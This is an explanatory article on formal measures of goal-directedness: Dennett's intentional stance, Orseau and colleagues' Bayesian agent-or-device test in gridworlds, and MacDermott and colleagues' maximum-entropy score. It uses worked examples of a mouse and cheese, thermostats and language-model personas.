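# Measuring how goal-directed a predictive model is: Bayesian, maximum-entropy and compression-based scores

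## What is a score of goal-directedness, and why ask for one about a predictor?

Goal-directedness is the extent to which a system's behaviour makes sense as the pursuit of a goal. People often ascribe goals to people, animals and sometimes devices such as thermostats, and a small literature in philosophy, cognitive science and machine learning tries to make this practice precise. A score of goal-directedness is a number, calculated from a system's behaviour, that is higher the more a goal-based account of that behaviour outperforms an account without goals.

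Language models are an awkward case for such a score. Developers first train them to predict the next piece of a text, and nothing in that training sets a goal about the world. It rewards a prediction for matching the text, regardless of what anyone does after reading it. Yet the output can read like the words of someone who badly wants something. Given the opening lines of a landlord's letter about unpaid rent, a model may continue with arguments, threats and a deadline. A person who wrote that letter would want the money. It is much less clear whether anything in the model wants the money, or wants anything at all, and whether anyone can measure the difference.

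MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, regard the pursuit of goals as critical to many concerns about harm from AI, and they hope that an empirical measure would help researchers and companies track how goal-directed language models are. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, recall an old disagreement in which some authors count thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents and others flatly refuse to, and they see a similar disagreement in current disputes about language models. They ask what it means for a system to behave *as if* it were an agent, and leave open whether a "true" agent needs something more. A score of goal-directedness is best read in the same way, as a rating of descriptions of behaviour that does not show whether the system has experiences.

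### The intentional stance

Much of the formal work starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) compares strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works from the thing's physical makeup and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the thing will work as its maker intended, which is how most of us predict an alarm clock. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent. They work out which beliefs, and then which desires, it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires.

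Dennett argues that a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the full sense of the word, and that there is nothing more to being one. He adds in the abstract of his *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) that this holds of a system "whatever its innards". By his own account, the view had won few converts. Measurement needs only his claim that anyone may adopt the stance towards anything, but how well it then predicts is an objective fact.

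Predictive success comes in degrees, which probabilities can record. In Dennett's chess example, the intentional stance often can't single out the move a player will make, but it narrows a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones.

Dennett also speaks of degree in another sense, which fits the scores less well. He compares the thermostat with a human being and finds no "magic moment" at which a mere mechanism becomes something that represents its world. Although the thermostat's behaviour is very easy to predict from its goal, he puts it at the bottom of the scale because too many interpretations fit it. The same mechanism, attached to other sensors, would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. As a system gains more ways of sensing and acting, fewer interpretations fit. A score that records only predictive success could therefore put a reliable thermostat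 above a forgetful person, so a high score is not a sign of a rich mind.

### Policies, utility functions and nats

Turning the stance into a calculation requires exact definitions of behaviour and of a goal. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), the situation includes everything the system has observed and done so far. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number for how much a hypothesised goal favours it. The function is part of the observer's description, and the observer need not assume that the system stores it.

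MacDermott and colleagues use a mouse as their running example. The mouse stands in the middle of a grid, with cheese on the left or right with equal probability. It can see where the cheese is and can move left or right. Suppose it moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. A goal description ("it wants the cheese, and acts on this four times in five") gives probability 0.8 to a move towards the cheese and 0.2 to a move away. Someone with no hypothesis gives each move probability 0.5.

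The usual way to compare two such forecasts is by *log-probability*, the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened. It is zero if the forecast gave the event probability 1, and more negative the lower that probability was. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, which is about 1.44 bits. For the mouse, the goal description has an average log-probability of 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50 nats per move, and the coin-flip forecast has ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the goal description has an advantage of 0.19 nats per move. If the mouse always went for the cheese, a perfect forecast would be possible, and its advantage would be 0.69 nats per move, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

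Log-probabilities add up over independent moves, so the score can be read as evidence for one description over another. If the mouse makes ten moves, eight towards the cheese and two away, the goal description makes that record about 6.9 times as probable as coin-flipping does. Overconfident descriptions score badly. One on which the mouse goes for the cheese 99 times in 100 averages −0.93 nats per move on the same mouse, which is worse than coin-flipping. A fair test of a goal hypothesis therefore has to allow for agents that make mistakes.

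The coin-flip forecast is the *null model*, the goal-free account that a goal hypothesis must beat. Dennett's notion already requires one, at least in the formulation that Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes, where the intentional stance must be the way to predict the system "most efficiently", not just a way that works. Uniform random choice is the simplest null model, but a weak one. Orseau and colleagues instead compare the agent description, which explains behaviour as the pursuit of some utility function, with a *device description*, which maps inputs directly to outputs without a goal.

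They give examples on both sides. A falling stone follows a parabola. Saying that it "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the shape of the path, whereas Newtonian physics predicts the path directly, so the device description is better. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the temperature is below the command, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the command" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, plays at a high level even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

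Like AlphaGo, a language model is a long list of weights. Anyone who has the weights can compute the probability of every output exactly, so a description of the model's goal can't predict better than the weights do. It can only improve on them by being shorter. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a similar objection to Dennett. He imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone, which would seem to make us believers only in the eyes of less capable observers. Dennett answered that the Martians would still miss something objective, the patterns that hold across indefinitely many physically different ways of, say, ordering 500 shares of General Motors. I find this reply persuasive for people, but applying it to a given language model requires finding a goal that covers a great deal of the model's behaviour in few words.

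### Base models, chat models and personas

A *base model* is a language model that has learned only to predict the next token of text (a word or a fragment of one). Developers train it by adjusting its weights to raise the log-probability it gives to the token that actually comes next, over a very large body of text. The trained model is already a policy in the sense above: the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the model supplies a probability for each possible token. To make it write, a program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, uniform guessing has a log-probability of −10.8 nats per token, so a forecast can lead it by far more than in the mouse example. Much of that possible lead has nothing to do with goals, because any forecast that builds in some English spelling and grammar will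 beat uniform guessing by a wide margin, whether or not it involves a purpose.

A *chat model* is a base model that developers have trained further, with examples and rewards, to act as an assistant. They typically start with sample conversations that contain the kind of reply they want. Then they have the model write its own replies, have people or another model grade them, and adjust the weights to make highly graded replies more probable. Grades attach numbers to outcomes, much as a utility function does, but they don't necessarily show the model's goal, because they are only part of how the policy was produced. The finished policy might be better described as pursuing something that merely went along with high grades in training, or as not pursuing anything. We would want to use a score of goal-directedness to find out which description fits.

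A *persona* is a character whose speech and choices a language model produces in a given context, such as the rent-chasing landlord or the helpful assistant of a chat product. McGregor and colleagues model a system's outward behaviour as a "transducer", an idea that fits personas well, although it was not devised for them. A transducer emits an output, takes an input and becomes a new transducer, with its own probabilities for everything that comes later. The landlord is the transducer that the base model becomes after the first lines of the letter. One set of weights contains a great many such policies, and a goal that predicts the landlord's sentences very well may be useless for predicting the model across all the texts it could continue. A score should therefore be reported with the contexts it covers.

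### The triviality problem

Dennett raised the main difficulty early on, using the lectern in his lecture room as an example. Suppose the lectern is a fully rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The intentional stance then correctly predicts that it will stay put. If a correct prediction is enough, everything is an intentional system. Dennett replied that the stance adds no predictive power here, because we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

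A utility function can be tailored to any behaviour. If the function gives 1 when the system does exactly what it in fact does, and 0 otherwise, the system maximises it perfectly. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches. Some utility function makes each twitch the best possible choice, but we learn nothing about the creature from the fact that such a function exists.

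McGregor and colleagues describe a goal as an environment together with a success signal, and call a policy optimal if it maximises the probability of at least one success. They prove that every system can then be interpreted as having some goal, possibly a trivial one, and that any deterministic policy, meaning one that never chooses at random, is the only optimal policy for some goal. The proof uses an environment in which any departure from the given behaviour permanently removes any chance of success. They call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", since one might have hoped to recognise agents by some special feature of their behaviour.

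A utility function can also explain a random policy, if we allow for agents that make mistakes. Their theorem does rule out a random policy being uniquely optimal, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies that would all have to be equally good. But a standard model of imperfect choice has the agent pick actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their utility. If the utility of each action is the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives it, this agent reproduces the policy exactly. A language model's own log-probabilities are therefore a utility function that "explains" every token it writes.

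The theorem most damages tests that check only for consistency. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose checking whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with interpreting it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals, instead of comparing predictions. Their check also looks at internal states, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. Still, if consistency with outward behaviour is guaranteed, finding a system consistent means little unless the goal was fixed in advance. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, go further and question whether one can in principle tell agents from non-agents in the way that Orseau and colleagues attempt. That seems to me too strong as an objection to graded scores, because they acknowledge that their framework cannot judge one ascription better or more natural than another,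 and scores are meant to make that comparison.

A second mouse always moves left, wherever the cheese is. It finds the cheese half the time, so no goal concerning the cheese predicts its moves better than chance, and its lead over the null model is zero. If the utility function can instead refer to the mouse's own movements, and gives 1 for going left, the forecast becomes perfect and the lead rises to 0.69 nats, the maximum. The mouse behaves the same way in both cases, and the score changes only because the goal may be about different things. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that scoring a language model with respect to the text it outputs would not be very insightful. A useful score has to measure goals concerning something the text might bring about, such as the rent arriving, and somebody has to choose what that is.

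Any serious measure must therefore restrict the goals it considers or penalise them. The test of Orseau and colleagues compares goals with device descriptions, and favours a goal only where it makes the observed behaviour more probable than they do. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), the measure of MacDermott and colleagues, can restrict the utility function to chosen features of the world, called *target variables*, that exclude the system's own actions. Measures based on description length penalise a goal by the number of bits needed to write it down, so a utility function that merely lists the behaviour takes about as many bits as the list.

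## How does the agent-or-device test work out a probability of agency?

Orseau and colleagues calculate the probability that a system is an agent from a full record of its inputs and outputs. They build two forecasts of the outputs, one averaged over many possible devices and the other over many possible goals. They then calculate how probable each forecast made the outputs that actually occurred. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, converts these two probabilities into a probability of agency. Someone must first decide what the system is and what counts as its inputs and outputs.

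### The device forecast

A device, for this purpose, can be any policy, a language model included. Since the observer doesn't know which device they are looking at, they average over a whole set and give each device a prior weight, its share of belief before any evidence comes in. The result is a *mixture*:

P(outputs | device) = Σ w(d) × d(outputs)

Here d(outputs) is the probability that device d gives to the whole series of outputs, given the inputs, and the weights w(d) add up to 1. As the record grows, devices that have predicted well make up a growing share of the average.

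The trials take place in a gridworld, a maze of square cells. A yellow triangle can move up, down, left or right unless a wall blocks it, and red, green, blue and magenta balloons are fixed in place. The experimenter can steer the triangle along any path. The test measures whether that path looks more like a trip to one of the balloons or a string of simple reactions.

A device's move in this maze can depend on two facts: the kind of cell ahead of it (a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons) and its own last move. Six kinds of cell and four moves make 24 contexts. A device that always makes the same move in the same context is a table with 24 entries, and there are 4^24 such tables, about 280 trillion. Orseau and colleagues also let a device be random to any degree in any context, and treat all degrees as equally likely beforehand. Averaging over all these devices gives a counting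 rule. The probability of a move is the number of times it has already followed the context, plus one, divided by the number of earlier visits to the context, plus four. In a new context, each move has probability 1/4. If the triangle turned right on all six earlier visits, turning right has probability 7/10.

A triangle that keeps circling a square of four empty cells encounters four contexts and always makes the same move in a given context. In 25 steps it encounters one context seven times and the other three six times each. The counting rule gives a probability of 1/120 to the moves in the first context and 1/84 to the moves in each of the others, so the whole walk has a probability of about 1 in 71 million. This is usually written as a negative log-likelihood, minus the natural logarithm of the probability, which here is 18.08 nats. Lower values mean better forecasts. Guessing uniformly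 among four moves would give 25 × ln 4 = 34.66 nats.

### The goal forecast

An agent description consists of a utility function and a model of the environment, from which the observer works out the best actions. In the maze, each balloon is a candidate goal, with a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 everywhere else, and the observer calculates the best moves from every cell. Several moves can tie for best, for instance when two routes are equally short.

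Real agents make mistakes, so the forecast uses an *epsilon-greedy* rule. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes one of the best actions, and with probability ε it takes one of the others, choosing evenly within each group. In the usual version from reinforcement learning, the random choice can also be a best action, but Orseau and colleagues exclude this so that the next step of the calculation is exact. The rule is crude because it makes a step slightly off the shortest route as likely as a step in the opposite direction. A policy that weights actions exponentially by their value would make the worse mistake less likely.

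Nobody knows ε beforehand either, so the forecast averages over all values from 0 to 1 with equal weight. Suppose the record has T actions, of which k were among the best. Write A for the number of possible actions and b for the number that tie for best at a given step. The average comes out as

P(actions | goal) = [product of 1/b over the k best actions] × [product of 1/(A − b) over the other T − k] × 1/(T + 1) × 1/C(T, k)

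where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of T. The last two factors are the value of the integral of (1 − ε)^k × ε^(T − k). They amount to treating every count of good actions from 0 to T as equally likely beforehand and, given the count, every order as equally likely.

For the mouse that went towards the cheese eight times out of ten, the formula gives 1/11 × 1/45 = 1/495. Coin-flipping gives 1/1024, so the record is 2.1 times as probable under the goal forecast as under coin-flipping. The ratio would have been 6.9 for an observer who knew from the start that the mouse was right 80 per cent of the time. It is lower here because ε is not known in advance.

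The average also includes values of ε near 1, which describe a system that reliably avoids the best actions. With only two actions the formula is symmetrical, so a mouse that runs away from the cheese ten times out of ten gets the same average, 1/11, as a mouse that runs to it every time. The test would report an agent with the goal "cheese" in both cases.

The way the epsilon-greedy forecast handles ties prevents a goal from scoring well just because it is consistent with every behaviour. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) recall a classical result from inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of goals from behaviour, that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with anything a system does. Under this goal, all four moves tie at every step, so the forecast gives each a probability of 1/4. The forecast then trails uniform guessing by ln(T + 1) nats,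 however the triangle moves.

The agent mixture is the average of these probabilities over the four balloons, with a weight of 1/4 each.

### The trials

The two mixtures start with equal prior probability, one half each, and the calculation allows no third possibility. By Bayes' rule,

P(agent | record) = P(outputs | agent) / [P(outputs | agent) + P(outputs | device)]

The probability of agency depends only on the difference between the two negative log-likelihoods. If the agent mixture's is 2.3 nats lower, the odds are 10 to 1 in favour of agency, and each further 2.3 nats multiplies the odds by ten. The same rule gives a probability for each particular goal or device.

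| What the triangle did | Device (nats) | Agent (nats) | Probability of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 0.00 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 1.00 |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | 1.00 |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | 0.00 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

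Circling is the clearest example of device-like behavior, and the agent forecast predicts it almost 3 nats worse than uniform guessing would. The straight trip to the magenta balloon gives odds of about 940 to 1 for agency, although the device forecast has some success there because a straight path repeats a few contexts. The triangle wasted 30 steps on its 66-step route to the blue balloon, but the agent forecast still leads by 11.49 nats because that balloon is hard to reach and a simple set of reactions would have been unlikely to produce the path.

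(Two of the printed figures don't quite add up. The paper's posterior for circling fits a device value of 18.08, the figure that the counting rule gives, better than 18.01. For the wall-following path it prints 17.24 as minus the logarithm of the probability of agency, where the two likelihoods imply 25.46. Neither slip changes a verdict.)

Orseau and colleagues admit that one may be tempted to say that the wall-following triangle wants to avoid walls. They answer that the temptation goes away because a rule as simple as "when there is a wall in front, turn right" can explain the path. That may be right, but the trial doesn't test it, because the list of goals included only the four balloons, not avoiding walls. The trial shows that the triangle wasn't heading for a balloon, which is a weaker finding than that it had no goal.

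When the test allows only two possibilities, a high probability of being a device can mean only that the device mixture predicted less badly than the agent mixture. In the random walk, the triangle has a probability of 0.92 of being a device, but uniform guessing would have had a log loss of 100 × ln 4 = 138.63 nats, lower than either mixture. If an observer added "it moves at random" as a third option with equal prior weight, that option would end up with about 95 per cent of the probability and the device mixture with about 5. The device mixture includes pure randomness as one extreme, but the observer has to discover that the moves are random context by context, which adds 3 nats to the loss.

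### A goal that changes

People often change goals partway through a movement, and psychologists studying how observers infer goals from movement have found that a model of the observer should allow for this. In one trial the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. If the agent forecast assumes a single fixed goal, half of this path looks like a series of mistakes. The agent forecast has a log loss of 92.14 nats, compared with 64.49 for the device forecast, so the test would classify the triangle as a device with near certainty.

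Orseau and colleagues therefore add a *switching prior*. At step t the forecast gives a probability of 1/(t + 1) to a change of goal and t/(t + 1) to carrying on with the old one, so that changes become less expected as time passes. The agent forecast now costs 30.30 nats and beats the device forecast by 34.18, the largest lead in any of the trials. (The switching prior does not combine well with the exact average over ε, so they use 50 evenly spaced values of ε instead, which is good enough for paths of up to a few hundred steps.)

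One change to the model of an agent moved the result by almost 62 nats and reversed the verdict. The switching prior limits how easily such a flexible forecast can make any system look like an agent, because each change of goal carries a penalty of about ln(t + 1) + ln 4 nats. At step 20 the penalty is 4.4 nats, while a perfectly predicted move saves at most ln 4 = 1.39 nats compared with uniform guessing. A new goal at that step therefore has to predict at least four moves to make up for its penalty, and a forecast that gave a triangle a new goal at every step would do worse than chance. The total penalty is small for a system that rarely needs a new goal, as here.

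### Stones, thermostats and AlphaGo

The paper does not apply the test to its informal examples of the stone, the thermostat and AlphaGo, but the formulas show what result each would get.

Suppose the stone's goal is just to reach the ground. Many paths achieve that equally well, and the formula divides the probability among all of them through the factors of 1/b. Newton's laws put nearly all the probability on the parabola that the stone follows. To make the goal specific enough that only this parabola satisfies it, we would have to write Newton's laws into the utility function, and the goal would then add nothing to those laws.

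A simplified thermostat can be described equally well as an agent or as a device. It has two readings (colder or warmer than the setting) and two responses (heating on or off), so there are four ways to respond to the readings, which gives four devices. It also has four natural goals: stay near the setting, stay away from it, get as warm as possible, and get as cold as possible. The best policy for each goal is a different one of the four devices. If the observer gives all eight descriptions matching weights and treats mistakes in the same way, both mixtures give every possible record the same probability, and the probability of agency stays at 0.5 however long the record is. With the device mixture from the maze, which has a separate mistake rate for every context, the test favours agency. After ten cold and ten warm readings, all with the right response, the device forecast gives the record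 a probability of 1/121 and the agent forecast gives it 1/42, so the probability of agency is 0.74. About half of the agent forecast's 1/42 comes from the goal of staying away from the setting, because a system that always avoids its best action fits the formula as well as one that always takes it.

For AlphaGo's policy network, the short description is the goal of winning at Go. To run the test with that goal, the observer needs the set of best moves in every position, which nobody can compute for full-size Go. They would need a substitute, perhaps a stronger program, and the epsilon-greedy rule would then count every move that differs from that program's choice as an equally bad mistake. Because the network plays well but not perfectly, the score would miss much of its skill. The example therefore supports the idea behind the test more than it supports these formulas.

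### What the observer puts in

Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective, and it does depend on what the observer believed beforehand. If the observer initially thought that only one such triangle in a hundred was an agent, the straight trip would raise the probability to 0.91, compared with 0.999 if the observer had started with equal odds. This effect is mild, and the length of the list of goals matters more. If the observer considered 10,000 equally likely goals instead of four, and none of the added goals fitted the path, the agent forecast would lose ln 2500 = 7.8 nats. That exceeds its lead of 6.85 nats, so the same trip would look more like the work of a device.

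Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that there is a right length for the list of possible goals. A tennis player may aim to win a match, to win it by a certain margin, or to win it within a certain time, and there is no general way to tell these goals apart. They conclude that goal-directedness "cannot claim to be an objective measure" and that a score only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. Abel and colleagues similarly argue that any measurement of agency depends on a "reference frame", meaning where the observer draws the system's boundary, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. To illustrate the boundary, they describe a learning program built on a neural network, where an observer may or may not count the random number generator as part of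 the agent. An observer of a language model must likewise choose whether to include the program that draws its tokens.

These arguments are sound, but they weaken the test less than they seem to. Two observers who specify the same devices, goals and weights will get the same number, and both can see which of their choices produced it. The result's dependence on those choices becomes a problem when someone reports a probability of agency without listing the goals used to calculate it.

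The paper's candidate for a device prior that avoids choosing which devices to include is the Solomonoff prior, named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. It covers every device that a computer program can describe and gives each a weight of 2^(−length), where length is the program's length in bits. The mixture's loss relative to the program that best describes the system is at most that program's length, however long the record. This guarantee also limits the evidence for agency, because one of the programs takes a goal as its input, plans for it and outputs the actions. Any agent is therefore also a device, with a description that is longer by the length of this planning program. If the planner takes 500 bits, the agent forecast can never lead the device forecast by more than 500 bits, or 347 nats, no matter how much evidence comes in.

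A deterministic device can also be rewritten as an agent, because a utility function can reward doing whatever the device's program does, and this function is only slightly longer than the program. The device forecast can therefore lead the agent forecast by at most a fixed amount plus ln(T + 1) for learning ε. With an all-inclusive prior, the result thus depends on a few constants, which vary with the programming language.

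The paper's alternative is a *speed prior*, which also penalizes a device for the time its program takes to run. Planning is slow, so a device that works by planning gets a low weight, which closes the loophole. But this favors the agent forecast, because its formula takes the best actions as given and isn't penalized for the large computation needed to find them (through the Bellman equation, which works out the value of an action from the values of the situations it can lead to). Orseau and colleagues recognize that everything may then look like an agent, and suggest doubling the length penalty on goals by using a weight of 2^(−2 × length) instead of 2^(−length).

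This repair is rough. For a goal that takes ten bits to describe, the extra penalty is 10 × ln 2 = 6.93 nats, which would have just cancelled the lead of 6.85 on the straight trip to the balloon. The factor of two is only an example, and the paper gives no argument for choosing it over 1.5 or 3. A fairer scheme would penalise the agent side for the planning time it actually uses, but the penalty would then depend, perhaps unavoidably, on the speed of the observer's computer. The paper suggests a prior that depends on the observer's computing limits and knowledge of the world, and it leaves open how closely the results would match human judgements.

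### Confidence is not strength

The test can give a wasteful route a higher score than a direct one. The straight trip to the magenta balloon yields odds of about 940 to 1 for agency, while the 66-step route yields about 98,000 to 1. The higher odds mean that the second path contains more evidence that the triangle was pursuing some balloon, not that it pursued its balloon more strongly.

The odds in favour of the better description can grow without limit as observations accumulate, at least where the descriptions can't imitate each other with only a fixed loss in log-probability. This is because log-probabilities add up, so a description that predicts even slightly better on average keeps increasing its lead. If a mouse goes towards the cheese in 600 of 1,000 moves and coin-flipping is the only device on offer, the formula puts the odds for the goal description at more than 20 million to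 one. The mouse that went for the cheese eight times out of ten pursues it much more strongly, but its odds are only 2 to 1 because there are just ten moves to judge it by. A probability of 0.999 therefore means that a goal description is better than the alternatives considered, but the goal may explain most of the behaviour or only a little of it.

This matters for any system that can quickly produce a lot of behaviour, such as a language model. With enough text, the probability of agency will settle near 0 or 1, however small the real difference is. Dividing the lead by the number of steps would help. MacDermott and colleagues do something similar in maximum entropy goal-directedness, which measures a policy's expected predictive advantage instead of the evidence accumulated from a record.

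A variant of the test avoids the problem by scoring the whole policy at once. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, note that the agent-or-device test had been run only in small gridworlds, and propose a ratio that is easier to estimate. The numerator is the probability of getting the policy by drawing a reward function at random and then finding a best policy for it. The denominator is the probability of getting it by drawing a policy at random. Their test problems have ten states and four actions, which allows 4^10 (about a million) deterministic policies, so the ratio cannot exceed that number, however long the system is observed.

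Computing the ratio directly is still too hard, because it involves every possible reward function. Xu and Rivera therefore train a classifier on policies of both origins to predict the origin of a new one. If it gives a probability p to the goal-based origin, the ratio is p/(1 − p), which follows from Bayes' rule with equal priors. The best clue was whether a policy includes moves that leave the system where it is, which goal-based policies tend to avoid. That is a reasonable sign in their problems, where the reward is spread at random over a small network of states, but a system whose goal was to stay put would look aimless.

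### Many agents in one system

So far the observer has known the maze and assumed that the triangle knows it too. Without that assumption, the triangle's goal is much harder to infer. It could go straight to the magenta balloon because it wants magenta, or because it wants green and mistakenly believes that the green balloon is there.

McGregor and colleagues make this freedom part of their framework. When they vary the goal they attribute to a system, they also vary the environment it supposedly believes in, and they allow environments that have nothing to do with the real one. They find that many combinations of goal and environment can make the same policy the only optimal one, and that these combinations "can be of very different character". In contrast, the classical theorems of decision theory derive a utility function from a person's preferences that is unique apart from simple changes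 such as a different unit.

The beliefs attributed to an agent also have to change with its goal. In this framework an agent wants to succeed at least once, and it may never learn whether it has. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that it has already succeeded and is now in a place where action A would bring a second success, and a 10 per cent chance that it has failed and needs action B. The rational choice is B, because a second success adds nothing. Someone watching the agent would think it believed it was in the unlikely place. Its behaviour fits the beliefs of an agent that always assumes it has not succeeded yet, which differ from what an impartial observer would conclude from the same inputs.

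Examining the system's internal workings does not remove the ambiguity. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) assigns each internal state a belief, meaning a probability distribution over some hidden fact. The assignment is consistent if every new input moves the system to a state whose belief is the one that Bayes' rule requires. One of the paper's examples is a machine that observes two kinds of event and stores only the difference between their counts. It can be interpreted as a reasoner working out which of two biased coins produces the events. If the coins land heads 70 and 30 per cent of the time, a stored difference of +3 corresponds to odds of 12.7 to 1 for the first coin. If they land heads 60 and 40 per cent of the time, the same state corresponds to odds of 3.4 to 1. Both interpretations are consistent with every step the machine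 can take, and its internal workings give no reason to prefer either.

This freedom has limits. Every machine allows a trivial interpretation, in which there is nothing to have beliefs about, but a machine with finitely many states allows a richer one only if some inputs rule out some changes of state. If such a machine's state can jump anywhere at random, it has no interesting beliefs to attribute. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo add a goal and require the system always to take the best action given its attributed beliefs. Their example is a machine whose whole state is a number between 0 and 1, and which outputs one action when the number is below 0.1188 and another when it is above. The number can be read as the probability that a hidden variable is in the first of two conditions. With this reading, 0.1188 is the point where the best action changes in a decision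 problem that an operations researcher solved in the 1970s. The hidden variable and the rewards are part of the interpretation and need not correspond to anything in the machine's surroundings.

The most general result of this kind concerns *regulators*, systems that keep something within bounds. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them from its inputs, provided the system is deterministic and moves in discrete steps. A thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 25 degrees qualifies. The beliefs may be trivial, as they are for a regulator that works without any sensing. The observer has to choose which range counts as good, because the thermostat's physics doesn't determine it. On this account, the norms and beliefs depend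 on the observer as well as the system. An observer who chooses a different range, or a different set of starting conditions from which regulation succeeds, will attribute different beliefs to the same device.

A probability of agency can still be meaningful when no single goal stands out, because the test adds up the contributions of all the goals on its list and the total can be high. In the trial where the goal changed, for example, between steps 3 and 19 the calculation had nearly ruled out one balloon but could not choose among the others, although the triangle was plainly going somewhere. However, the list had only four goals and the map was fixed. If beliefs could also vary, far more pairs of belief and goal would fit the same path, and the observer would need a reason to prefer one, such as knowing who built the system and for what purpose.

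## How does maximum-entropy goal-directedness work?

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which MacDermott and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, measures how much of a policy's behaviour a goal predicts. Its null model is uniform guessing. Watching a system for longer makes its MEG score more accurate, whereas the probability of agency in Orseau and colleagues' test keeps drifting towards 0 or 1. MacDermott and colleagues also use a different account from Orseau and colleagues of how agents make mistakes, and some of their results depend heavily on it.

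### From a causal model to a forecast

The calculation starts from a causal model, which consists of a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and the probability of each variable given its causes. The model of the mouse has three variables: which side the cheese is on, the mouse's move, and whether the mouse gets the cheese. The observer marks the move as a *decision* and adds a *utility* variable that depends on whether the mouse gets the cheese. Both labels are hypotheses, and the score measures how well they predict the move. The arrows must be causal because the prediction depends on what would happen if the mouse made moves it never makes.

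The observer then has to say how an agent with this goal would behave. Assuming that the agent always takes the best move would be too strict, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success that some policy could reach. If the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1, the mouse's expected utility can lie anywhere between −1 and +1. For each level, they find the most random policy that reaches it. They measure randomness by *entropy*, the average of minus the log-probability of the choices, which is zero for a certain choice and 0.69 nats for a coin flip. Each of these maximum entropy policies is a forecast of the mouse's behavior, assuming only that the mouse wants cheese and gets it at a given rate.

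In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain that choosing the most random policy that fits the known facts minimises the forecaster's worst-case expected log loss over all distributions that fit those facts. They also explain that only the randomness of the agent's choices should count, given what the agent knows when it makes them. Counting the randomness of outcomes too would bias the forecast towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky results.

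For a policy π and a utility function U, the score is

MEG(π, U) = max over π* of E[ Σ ( ln π*(action) − ln(1/A) ) ]

Here π* ranges over the maximum entropy policies for U, A is the number of possible actions at a decision, and the sum covers all the decisions. E averages over the behavior of the real policy π, so each π* is scored on how well it predicts what the system does, and the measure uses the best of these scores.

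For a single decision, every maximum entropy policy chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(β × the action's expected utility), where β is the rationality parameter. Such a *soft-optimal* policy goes to the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β). This is one half at β = 0 and 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8 at β = ln 2.

Suppose that the mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The forecast with β = ln 2 matches it exactly and leads coin-flipping by 0.19 nats, which is the mouse's score. A forecast with β = 1 expects success 88 per cent of the time and leads by 0.17. At β = 2 the forecast expects 98 per cent, and its lead turns into a deficit of about an eighth of a nat, because the mouse's failures are so surprising. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, the best β is infinite and the score is 0.69. (The paper labels the 80 per cent policy with the number 0.8, which is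 its chance of getting the cheese. Its expected utility is 0.6.)

### What the score guarantees

Multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change which outcomes an agent should prefer, and it doesn't change MEG either. If the utilities double, the best β halves and the forecast stays the same. MEG adapts an older technique, *inverse reinforcement learning* with maximum causal entropy. That technique lacks this property when applied directly to a known utility function, because β is then in effect fixed at 1. A mouse that always gets the cheese would have an average log-probability of −0.13 with the original utilities and −0.018 with doubled ones, so it would seem to want the cheese more after a change of units. MacDermott and colleagues give these two figures alongside the 0.19 for the 80 per cent mouse, but both are for the mouse that always gets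 the cheese. For the 80 per cent mouse, doubling the utilities would make the forecast worse, from −0.53 to −0.82.

The invariance also covers multiplication by a negative number, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, the same as a mouse that always runs to it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this result because they want to know how likely it is that a policy's performance on a goal is an accident, and a policy that always fails is not failing by accident. They mention a simple fix, making the score negative whenever the policy does worse than random choice. Without that fix, a published score should include the sign of β so that readers can tell pursuit from avoidance.

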